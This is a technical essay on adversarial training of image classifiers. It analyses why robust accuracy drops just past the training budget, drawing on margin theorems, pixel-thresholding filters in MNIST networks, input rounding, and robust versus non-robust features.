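When ε is smaller than an image's margin, the image is already robust at ε. A successful training step keeps the worst-case logit margin positive, so the image stays robust, but its margin can grow or shrink as long as it stays above ε. Suppose ε = 0.3, and the logit margin is 2.5 at the edge of the budget and falls by 25 per unit of perturbation beyond it. The image's margin is then 0.3 + 2.5/25 = 0.40. If a step raises the logit margin at the edge to 3 but also raises the rate to 60, the image's margin drops to 0.3 + 3/60 = 0.35 (own calculation). The training loss has improved, but the image can now be attacked successfully at test budgets between 0.35 and 0.40.

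When ε is larger than an image's margin, a perturbation within the training budget can make the model misclassify the image, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will preserve the margin. Suppose the logit margin is 2 on the clean image and falls by 20 per unit of perturbation. The image's margin is then 0.1, and the worst-case logit margin at ε = 0.3 is −4. After a training step, the logit margin might start at 0.5 and fall by 10 per unit. The worst-case value has improved to −2.5, but the image's margin has halved to 0.05 (own calculation). If ε is too large for many images, training can lower their loss while their margins stay near zero.

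When an image's margin equals ε, training pushes the margin higher, so the theorem gives no reason to expect margins to collect exactly at ε. Margins just above ε are more plausible, since the attacks used in training fail on those images and their gradients are weak once m is large.

The theorem covers one image and a loss equal to the negative logit margin. Real training uses cross-entropy and updates the weights on a whole batch, so a step can worsen the results on some images. Ding and colleagues extend the lower-bound result approximately to cross-entropy if ε is no larger than a slightly conservative version of the margin. They have no such guarantee for larger ε.

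Ding and colleagues also drew a prediction from the theorem. If a large ε fails because it exceeds most margins at the start of training, raising the budget gradually should help. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a fixed budget of 24/255 scored about 10 percent at every test budget, which is chance. When they raised the budget linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs, the network reached 58.36 percent clean accuracy and 41.13 percent robust accuracy at 8/255.

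That fits the theorem, though an easier start might help for other reasons too. The gradual start prevents some runs from collapsing, but it hardly changes the margins where training at a fixed budget already works. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the median estimated margin is 0.88 with either schedule, and the upper quartiles are 2.10 and 2.13. A quarter of the estimated margins are zero under both schedules because the network misclassifies those images.

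### Maximum-margin results for linear models

The boundary at 0.5 in the one-dimensional example is an instance of a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which Wu and Yu (2019) restate in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*. The theorem applies when a linear boundary can separate the two classes and the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss is. For almost all such datasets, gradient descent with a small constant step size converges in direction to the hard-margin support vector machine from any starting point. This is the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

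Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved a similar result for adversarial training. With ℓ2 perturbations, the classifier converges in direction to the same maximum-margin solution, but faster. The error after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/log T when training on clean data.

The solution is the same because, when the weight vector w has ℓ2 length 1, the worst ℓ2 perturbation lowers every example's logit margin by exactly ε. Subtracting the same amount from every margin doesn't change which w maximizes the smallest margin. The training budget therefore has no effect on the final boundary, as long as some linear classifier can separate the perturbed data. With linear classifiers and ℓ2 perturbations, the drop in robust accuracy would not follow the training budget.

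In the ℓ∞ norm, the worst perturbation lowers the logit margin by ε‖w‖₁, which differs between weight vectors of the same ℓ2 length. A larger budget favours vectors with a small ℓ1 norm, which put most of their weight on a few pixels. Li and colleagues show that training then converges to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin under the worst-case perturbation. The budget therefore influences the boundary, but training still moves it as far as possible from the perturbed examples.

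Clarysse and colleagues analysed a case where the attacker can change only the one feature that determines the label. Adversarial training then gives the maximum-margin classifier for a dataset in which every example has moved towards the boundary. The classifier's weight on that feature, relative to its weight on all the others, is proportional to r − 2ε, where r is the distance between the classes along the feature and ε is the training budget. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, as in their simulations, the relative weight is a quarter of what it is without adversarial training (own calculation). The training budget tilts the boundary, which can make the classifier worse, but it doesn't move the boundary to a distance just over ε from the examples.

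These results also depend on how training updates the weights on the perturbed examples. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training with gradient steps reaches a large margin in polynomially many steps. Gradient steps on clean data may need exponentially many. Adversarial training may also need exponentially many rounds if each round fits the model completely to the current perturbed examples, using an arbitrary minimizer of the training loss.

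Complete refitting may even fail to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues analysed a linear model in which the attacker and the trainer take turns responding optimally to each other. They call a feature non-robust if the budget is at least as large as the feature's average value in a class. The attacker can push the average of such a feature across zero, so it points to the wrong class. If the model gives the feature a positive weight in one round, the next refit makes the weight zero or negative, and the attacker then reverses direction. With enough non-robust features and strong enough regularization, the weights never converge.

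When Balcan and colleagues put the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimized the result directly, the solution gave non-robust features zero weight, so the objective itself doesn't cause the problem in this example. Ordinary adversarial training takes many small steps and falls between these two extremes, so neither result describes it exactly. The maximum-margin theorems assume that a linear classifier can fit the perturbed data, which isn't true when the budget is too large for the data.

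Even where the theorems hold, they concern only the training example nearest to the boundary, while a robustness curve depends on all the margins. Wu and Yu trained a logistic regression without adversarial perturbations on the zeros and ones of MNIST, which a linear boundary can separate. The smallest margin rose towards that of the support vector machine, as the theorem predicts, but the average margin fell sharply and the whole histogram of margins shifted towards zero. Maximizing the smallest margin can thus make most images less robust.

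Wu and Yu report the same trade-off for neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but that evidence is weaker. They estimated each margin by dividing the logit margin by the steepest slope found at random points nearby. Their PGD attack also looks too weak. On MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, it left their standard convolutional network with 87.52 percent accuracy, while heavier attacks left Ding and colleagues' standard network with 22.78 percent. The logistic regression result doesn't rely on estimated margins, because the distance formula is exact for that model.

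### Why deep networks may not follow

The best-known maximum-margin results for deep networks cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the scores by a fixed power of that constant. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units and no bias terms have this property. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) summarizes the main theorem, by Lyu and Li. Once the training loss is small enough, gradient descent with infinitely small steps moves the weights towards a direction that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

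The margin in this theorem is not the distance from an image to the decision boundary. For two classes with labels yᵢ = ±1, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as

γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ/‖θ‖)

γ is the smallest logit margin on the training set after scaling the weights to length 1. The scaling prevents the margin from growing just because all the scores are multiplied by a constant. But γ doesn't include how steeply the scores change with the input (g), which matters as much as the logit margin (m) in d − ε ≈ m/g. The formula for γ also uses fixed examples xᵢ, whereas adversarial training replaces the perturbed examples at every step.

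The theorem also guarantees only that the KKT conditions hold, which is necessary for a maximum of the margin but not sufficient. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* shows that even in fully connected ReLU networks of depth 2, a KKT point may not be a local maximum of the margin.

Later work covers a wider range of networks and optimizers but does not close this gap. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) still described residual networks, the type that Ding and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, as poorly understood because they are not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves convergence to the KKT conditions for some non-homogeneous networks under additional assumptions. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for a family of optimizers, a margin starts to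 grow once the network reaches perfect training accuracy, but which margin grows depends on the optimizer. The 2026 work on Adam and Muon still relies on the KKT conditions.

Networks can also learn a boundary with a smaller input margin than the data allow. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) showed this with artificial data in 100 dimensions. The classes sat at +a and −a along one direction, so a straight boundary could separate them with a margin of at most a. They also alternated every 10 units along another direction, so a more complicated boundary could separate them with a margin of up to 5 (own calculation).

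When *a* was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight boundary, although the margin there was much smaller. Test accuracy was 100 percent throughout. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that keep all the examples of a class in one connected region. They used ordinary training, but their result shows that a network with 10 hidden layers can fail to find the largest input margin even on perfectly separable data.

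The MNIST networks in the previous section provide evidence from adversarial training itself. With the same architecture and data, training at 0.3 produced far larger margins than training at 0.2, so the networks trained at 0.2 could have had larger margins than they did. Ding and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the largest average margin on validation images, which should have favoured larger margins. The comparison doesn't contradict the theorems, because they concern the nearest training example and these margins were measured on test images. It does show that the pull towards large margins either was too weak to move the drop away from the training budget or acted on the wrong kind of margin.

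### Estimated ℓ2 margins

If training moved margins to just past ε and left them there, every network's median margin would be slightly above the training budget, and its quartiles would be close together. The table gives the quartiles of the Carlini-Wagner margin estimates for Ding and colleagues' ℓ2 networks, and the median divided by the training budget (own calculation).

| Dataset and training budget (ℓ2) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Median ÷ budget |
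|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 1.19 | 1.57 | 1.95 | – |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 1.58 | 1.95 | 2.33 | 1.95 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 1.85 | 2.43 | 2.82 | 1.22 |
| MNIST, 3.0 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 3.39 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, 4.0 | 1.38 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 0.64 |
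| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 0.35 |

The margins do not cluster at the training budget in any of these networks. The MNIST network trained at 1.0 has a median margin of nearly twice its budget. On CIFAR-10, the median stays between 0.76 and 0.96 as the budget increases fivefold.

The MNIST network trained at 1.0 shows most clearly that margins can keep growing past ε. The standard network's lower quartile is 1.19, so most images already had margins above 1.0 without adversarial training. All three quartiles are 0.38 or 0.39 larger in the adversarially trained network (own calculation). Margins therefore grew by about the same amount across the distribution, including for images that were already robust at a budget of 1.0. This fits a loss that still rewards a larger worst-case logit margin after an image has become robust.

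At larger training budgets, the lower quartile of the margins falls behind the upper quartile. Compared with the standard MNIST network, training at a budget of 4.0 raises the upper quartile by 1.80 but the lower quartile by only 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the lower quartile reaches zero at a budget of 2.0. Theorem 3.1 allows this pattern when ε exceeds the margins of many images, though the pattern may also reflect images that no network of this size could classify robustly.

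After each training epoch, Ding and colleagues also used a similar attack to estimate the margins of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. For the network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the margins started near zero and grew on average, but by the end 37.8 percent were still below 0.05, while others had passed 2.5. With MMA training, which fits the perturbation size to each image, 20.4 percent ended below 0.05.

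Ding and colleagues interpret this as training that enlarges the margins of easy images and neglects the hard ones. That is plausible, but the 37.8 percent probably includes many images that the network gets wrong without any attack, since its clean accuracy on test images is only about 65 percent. The histogram therefore shows that training with a budget of 2.5 makes the network misclassify many images even when they are unperturbed. It is weaker evidence that the boundary runs close to images that the network classifies correctly.

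The maximum-margin theorems for deep networks require the network to fit its training data. In the same histogram, more than a third of the training margins are below 0.05, so the network is far from fitting images perturbed at a budget of 2.5. The theorems' conditions are much closer to being met on MNIST at 0.3, where the sharp drop in robust accuracy appears.

### How margins change in the ℓ∞ norm on natural images

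Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) provide more recent ℓ∞ data in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They chose training settings for the best robust accuracy at 8/255, then tested the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack at five budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection. Because the budgets are unevenly spaced, the table divides each difference between neighbouring accuracies by the gap between their budgets, giving the percentage of images per 1/255 of margin (own calculation).

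| Margin, in units of 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 to 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 to 8 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 8 to 12 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 to 16 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The networks misclassify a further 14 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 52 percent of Tiny-ImageNet images without an attack. On CIFAR-10, margins are most common just past 8/255, but only slightly more common than just before it. The CIFAR-10 network is larger and more accurate than Ding and colleagues' plain network, whose accuracy fell slightly less in the step past 8/255 than in the step before. Better training may therefore produce a weak concentration of margins past the budget. Tiny-ImageNet has no such concentration, and larger margins are rarer there.

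Xu and colleagues also measured how individual margins change during a single training step. They define the speed of the decision boundary relative to an image as the rate of change of that image's margin, so a negative speed means that the boundary is moving closer. In the ℓ∞ norm, the speed is

s = (∇θφ · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ‖₁

where φ is the logit margin at the nearest boundary point and θ′ is the direction and speed at which training changes the weights. The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the logit margin at that point. The denominator is the steepness of the logit margin with respect to the input. As in the one-dimensional example, a steeper score makes the boundary move more slowly for the same change in logit margin.

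This formula also shows why the loss controls the margin of a robust image only indirectly. Training computes its gradient at the worst perturbation within ε, but the speed depends on the effect of the update at the boundary, which lies outside ε. The update can have different effects at these two points, and no term in the loss corrects the difference.

Xu and colleagues took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks and gave each one step of adversarial training at 8/255. The first had 85 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy, and the second had 75 percent clean accuracy and 42 percent robust accuracy. The step should most help correctly classified images in the training batch whose margins are below 8/255. But it moved the decision boundary closer to 28.8 percent of these images in the first network and 29.4 percent in the second.

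Some of these images may have had a higher loss after the step, because it lowered the loss on other images in the batch at their expense. Some may instead have had a lower loss but a smaller margin, as Theorem 3.1 allows when ε exceeds the margin. The published percentages don't separate the two causes. They also come from one step on one batch per network, with an attack that may find only a locally nearest boundary point. Still, a step that shrinks the margins of almost 30 percent of the vulnerable images helps explain why CIFAR-10 margins stay spread out instead of converging to ε.

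### Margins in directions that training attacks rarely use

The margin is the distance to the decision boundary in only the most vulnerable direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured the distance in other directions, by limiting the attack to perturbations of particular spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies are fine patterns. They compared standard networks with networks trained against ℓ2 PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

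On all three datasets, adversarial training increased the margins most at high frequencies. In the standard ImageNet network, the high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency margins grew most even though the perturbations that PGD found during training had almost no high-frequency content. Training at a given ε therefore changes the network far outside the region the training loss covers.

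Larger margins in some frequency directions do not by themselves raise robust accuracy at larger test budgets, because an attacker who can use any frequency will choose the direction in which the boundary is closest. The overall margins could in principle still cluster near ε while the distances in other directions grow. However, the measurements rule out the simpler explanation that training leaves the network unchanged beyond the training budget.

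In a smaller experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the vulnerable direction itself. They took a standard CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 training images with versions perturbed just enough to change the label, and continued training with the original labels. This perturbation size corresponds to ε equal to the margin in Theorem 3.1. The distance to the boundary in the direction of the original perturbation grew greatly for these 100 images, which put the boundary well past the perturbed versions. It grew much less for 1,000 images left unchanged.

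Other researchers have treated such overshoot as a defect. Xu and colleagues credit Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) with improving robust training by reducing an "unwarranted increase in the margin along adversarial directions". This suggests that margins don't normally stop just past ε, since there would then be little excess to reduce.

### What a cluster just past ε requires

MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm is then the exception. The relation d − ε ≈ m/g gives a rough estimate of how fast the logit margin must fall to produce its cluster of margins. For the boundary to lie within 0.1 of the budget, the rate g just past ε must exceed 10m. That means a rate above 50 for an image with m = 5 at the edge of the budget, and above 100 for one with m = 10 (own calculation).

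The training loss does not explain why the scores become this steep at the same perturbation size on nearly every image. Something in the network or the data must cause this agreement across images, such as learned pixel thresholds that apply to all of them.

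## How MNIST networks learn pixel thresholds that fail together

In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of two MNIST networks that they had adversarially trained at 0.3 and that differed only in their random starting weights. In each network, only three of the 32 first-layer filters had any effect, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. In a standard network of the same design, no filter stood out from the rest.

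A filter usually combines a small patch of neighbouring pixels, but a filter with one non-zero weight only rescales the image. The network then subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a pixel of value x, the output is

ReLU(αx − β)

A unit that computes ReLU(αx − β) from a pixel value x outputs zero until x exceeds β/α, then rises linearly, so it acts as a thresholding filter. The first layer of the robust networks therefore produces three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

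Nobody built these filters into the networks, so they must have come from adversarial training. They also appear in networks trained against several kinds of attack at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that MNIST networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together use thresholding to resist the ℓ∞ attacks. (The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.)

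### A threshold at 0.35

Mądry and colleagues don't give the values of the three thresholds, so this example uses a network with a single filter, ReLU(x − 0.35). The background of an MNIST digit is black (0), and the strokes are mostly white (1). An attacker with a budget of 0.34 can raise a background pixel to 0.34, but the filter still outputs exactly zero, so the change doesn't reach the later layers. With a budget of 0.36, the output can rise to 0.01. White pixels are safer because their output stays positive until the budget reaches 0.65.

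The network applies the same filter to every pixel of every image, so the attacker gains influence over the background at the same perturbation budget in all images. The shared filter therefore explains the agreement across images that the training loss doesn't.

An output of 0.01 is tiny, but an ℓ∞ attacker can produce it at every background pixel at once. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* that about 82 percent of MNIST pixels are close to 0 (background) and 8 percent are close to 1 (strokes), or about 643 and 63 of the 784 pixels in an image. The table shows the worst case for each group (own calculation).

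| Test budget ε | Highest output, one background pixel | Lowest output, one stroke pixel | Background total | Stroke total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 41 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 32 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 96 | 9 |

The background total overtakes the stroke total at a budget of about 0.38. A real network does more than add up pixels, and a real attacker would brighten only the pixels that make the image look like another digit. But the totals illustrate how a background signal that is negligible at one pixel can add up to more than the digit's own signal within a few hundredths of the threshold.

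The later layers can amplify this leak. During training at 0.3, the background output is zero under every allowed perturbation, so the training loss never penalizes later layers for reacting strongly to faint background outputs. Mądry and colleagues found that the second-layer weights of the robust networks cover a much wider range than those of the standard network, which would make such reactions stronger. In the relation d − ε ≈ m/g, hundreds of background pixels add to the slope g, but only above the threshold.

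At a budget of 0.40, every stroke pixel still has a higher output than every background pixel, so a network could in principle recognize the digit. This network fails at a smaller budget because it never trained on images whose background pixels pass the threshold.

A thresholding filter would not produce the same cliff in the ℓ2 norm, because the number of background pixels an attacker can raise by a given amount grows gradually with the budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the attacker can raise at most 32 pixels by 0.35, and with 3.0 at most 73 (own calculation). Raising all 643 background pixels by 0.35 takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 8.9, which is larger than any ordinary ℓ2 budget.

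### Nearly binary pixels

Thresholding works on MNIST because few pixels have values near the threshold. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 80 percent of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6 percent are between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the rounded values of only the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, about 47 out of 784 (own calculation).

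*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) analysed an idealized version of such data. Every pixel is −1 or +1, and each of the two classes has a template. A pixel matches its class's template with probability ½ + τ, where τ is small. Rounding each pixel to −1 or +1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1 (0.5 on the MNIST scale), so a classifier that rounds first keeps its full accuracy at every budget below 1. Past 1 the attacker can flip any pixel, so all the correctly classified images have the same margin and the robustness curve drops vertically.

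In this model, the margins are similar even without rounding. Schmidt and colleagues show that the best linear classifier is robust on nearly every image at a budget of τ and on almost none at 3τ. Its score sums many independent pixels, so it is nearly the same for every image of a class. With 784 pixels and τ = 0.19, the margins average 0.19 on the MNIST scale, with a standard deviation of only 0.017 (own calculation). This averaging may help explain why even a standard MNIST network loses most of its accuracy within a narrow range of ℓ∞ budgets. The effect must be weaker for real digits, though, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

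### Rounding compared with adversarial training

If thresholding provides most of the robustness on MNIST, a network that rounds its input should be robust without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues both tested this, as did Schott, Rauber and colleagues in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.3.

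| Evaluation | Rounded input, standard training | Network released by Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | at least 88.6 | – |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 74.64 | 89.72 |
| Schott and colleagues | 64 | 88 |

The results for rounding differ by almost 25 points, and attack strength probably explains much of the gap. A rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows gradients needs an approximation to get past it. Tramèr and colleagues report the result of one attack, an iterated version of FGSM. Schott and colleagues ran attacks with approximate gradients, numerically estimated gradients and perturbations computed on other networks, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They then reset each changed pixel to either 0.5 or its original value, which shrinks the perturbation without changing the rounded image. The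 three rounding networks were trained separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but 88.6 percent is probably too high.

Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training performs "not much better than simple input binarization". That holds for the median ℓ∞ margin, which they report as 0.34 for both networks. But at a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is 24 points higher, because fewer images have margins below the training budget.

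Rounding leaves these smaller margins because flipping 47 pixels is often enough to fool the network. When Schott and colleagues let the attacker change any pixels by any amount, 11 pixels were enough to fool the rounding network on half of the images. An ℓ∞ attacker can flip more pixels than that, although most of them probably lie along the edges of the strokes.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that rotating each digit by 20 degrees before attacking it weakened both the rounding network and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. Both fell to 65 percent accuracy, although they misclassified fewer than 5 percent of the rotated digits without an attack. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both below 50 percent. Rotation blurs the edges of the strokes and so probably creates more grey pixels, which would lower the accuracy of any network that relies on thresholds.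 Tramèr and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Rounding also speeds up adversarial training. Eykholt and colleagues needed 273 minutes of ordinary adversarial training to reach 90 percent robust accuracy at 0.3, but 19 minutes with a rounding step in front of the network. Each training step took about as long in both cases, so the network with rounding needed far fewer steps. Much of the adversarial training time on MNIST may therefore go into finding thresholds.

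### Moving the threshold away from the training budget

Eykholt and colleagues also tested their networks past the training budget. All the networks had the same architecture, and the rounding networks used a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Network | ε = 0.30 | ε = 0.35 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 0.3 (Mądry and colleagues) | 89.72 | 34.88 | 54.8 |
| Rounding, standard training | 74.64 | 64.11 | 10.5 |
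| Rounding, adversarial training at 0.3 | 91.14 | 87.13 | 4.0 |

The first and last networks were both trained at 0.3, but just past that budget one loses 55 points of robust accuracy and the other, which uses rounding, loses 4. Training at 0.3 is therefore not enough by itself to cause a sharp drop just past 0.3. This comparison is the best evidence that the position of the threshold determines where the drop happens.

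The attack on the rounding networks used approximate gradients, so it probably overestimates their robust accuracy. But this can't easily explain such a large difference. Even if the last network's true accuracy at 0.35 were 20 points lower than measured, it would still be almost twice that of the network without rounding.

The first row also helps show how robust accuracy falls between 0.3 and 0.4. Ding and colleagues measured 0.11 percent robust accuracy at 0.4 for the same released network, so the network loses about 55 points in the first half of that interval and 35 in the second (own calculation). This agrees with the median margin of 0.34 from Schott and colleagues. The images fail over a range of almost 0.1, as one would expect from a leak that grows past the threshold and affects some images sooner than others.

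Robust accuracy also falls more slowly past 0.3 in the two rounding networks that Schott and colleagues tested. One is the network compared above. The other, Binary ABS, learns a separate model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the rounded image. Because accuracy is 50 percent at the median margin, we can work out the average loss between 0.3 and that point (own calculation).

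| Network | Accuracy at 0.3 | Median margin | Points lost per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88% | 0.34 | 9.5 |
| Rounding, standard training | 64% | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0.44 | 1.9 |

Schott and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would have outperformed the adversarially trained network if the test budget had been 0.35 instead of 0.3.

### Why a threshold might settle near the budget

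A threshold t blocks every perturbation of a black pixel if t is at least ε, and it keeps white pixels visible if t is below 1 − ε. With a training budget of 0.3, any threshold from 0.3 to just below 0.7 meets both conditions. A threshold of 0.5 would suit the data as well as 0.35 and would resist much larger attacks, so something else must favour the lower end of the range.

Thresholds may settle at the training budget because a lower threshold gives a stronger stroke signal. Under the worst allowed attack, a white pixel has the value 1 − ε, and the filter ReLU(x − t) returns 1 − ε − t. With ε = 0.3, this is 0.4 for a threshold of 0.3 but only 0.2 for a threshold of 0.5 (own calculation). A stronger signal makes a larger logit margin easier to reach, and the training loss always falls as that margin grows. Training would therefore lower the threshold until it reaches the training budget,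 below which background perturbations pass through the filter.

This argument is incomplete. A network with a threshold at 0.5 could double α and get the same stroke signal. Networks also learn several thresholds, which may serve different purposes. A high threshold protects better against brightened background pixels, and a low one protects better against dimmed strokes.

Measuring the threshold β/α in networks trained at several budgets would test this argument directly. Mądry and colleagues inspected robust networks trained only at 0.3. If the argument is right, a network trained at 0.2 should have a threshold just above 0.2. Ding and colleagues found that the drop moved with the training budget, which is consistent with this prediction. But they measured accuracy, not thresholds, so some other change in the network could have moved the drop.

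The range of workable thresholds narrows as the training budget ε grows, from 0.3–0.7 at ε = 0.3 to 0.45–0.55 at ε = 0.45. The strongest possible stroke signal, 1 − 2ε, shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 between those two budgets and reaches zero at ε = 0.5 (own calculation). This may be why adversarial training on MNIST so often fails at budgets of 0.4 and above.

With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can also turn every image the same grey. More generally, if D is the largest difference between corresponding pixels of two images, an attacker with a budget of D/2 can turn both into the image halfway between them. If the two show different digits, any classifier must then get at least one wrong. Two MNIST digits nearly always have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so the budget needed to do this is nearly always 0.5.

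### Weaknesses of thresholding

Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. This failure needs an explanation, because rounding gives considerable robustness without adversarial training.

One likely cause is that a ReLU threshold protects the background but not the strokes. With a threshold of 0.35 and a budget of 0.3, an attacker can reduce the output of a white pixel from 0.65 to 0.35, almost by half (own calculation). Rounding would instead keep that pixel at 1. After ordinary training, the later layers have no particular defence against dimmed strokes. The two robust networks learned more than thresholding, since their class biases were also very uneven, in a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that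 the networks learned to predict them more cautiously.

Schmidt and colleagues had more success with hand-built thresholds at a smaller budget. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1 and no adversarial training, the network was nearly as robust to attacks of size 0.1 as the best networks of 2018. An attack of that size can reduce the first filter's output for a white pixel only from 0.9 to 0.8 (own calculation).

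In the experiments with adversarial training, the filters' ε equaled the training budget. The fixed filters improved robustness at each training budget and let the network reach the same robustness with fewer training images. On CIFAR-10, thresholding filters made no significant difference.

Thresholds give little protection against an attacker who can change a few pixels completely. Schott and colleagues found that changing four pixels fooled the network from Mądry and colleagues on half of the images, compared with nine pixels for an undefended network. Its median margin in the ℓ2 norm was 1.4, only slightly above the undefended network's 1.1.

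Gradient attacks can miss this weakness because a filter has zero gradient at any pixel below its threshold. The same network's median margin was 4.8 under an ℓ2 version of PGD but 1.4 under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found a strong correlation between thresholding filters in MNIST networks and vulnerability to label-only ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

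For ℓ∞ attacks with budgets below the threshold, the zero gradient is accurate because changing a background pixel has no effect. With budgets just past the threshold, it can cause PGD to miss perturbations that succeed. For example, with a threshold of 0.35 and a test budget of 0.36, a random start puts only about 1.4 percent of the background pixels above the threshold (own calculation). The gradient is still zero at the other background pixels, so it doesn't indicate that raising them further would help.

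Schott and colleagues ran several ℓ∞ attacks on the network from Mądry and colleagues. At the training budget of 0.3, each attack on its own left the network with between 89 and 93 percent accuracy, but the estimates of its median margin ranged from 0.34 to 0.53. A weak attack can therefore give a nearly correct accuracy at the training budget and still make the drop past it look later and more gradual than it is.

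## Which features survive training at a given budget

The pixel thresholds in MNIST networks illustrate a more general explanation, in which adversarial training makes a network ignore every feature an attacker can reverse within the training budget ε and rely on the rest. An attacker with a slightly larger test budget can reverse some of the remaining features too. If most of them take only a little more than ε to reverse, robust accuracy collapses just past ε, but if most take much more, it holds up well beyond ε.

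### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a definition of such features for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the average stays at least that high under the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

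E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful but non-robust feature is positively correlated with the correct label without an attack and negatively correlated with it under attack. The same feature can be robust at 2/255 and non-robust at 8/255, because robustness is measured under the worst perturbation within ε, and a larger ε allows more perturbations.

Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label, whereas adversarial training discourages using non-robust features, as in Balcan and colleagues' linear model.

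Ilyas and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10 by replacing the training images. For each one, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. A new network trained on the altered images, without adversarial training, was accurate on the normal test images and fairly robust. When they used a standard network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

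In another experiment, each training image was perturbed slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images classified unaltered test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered images.

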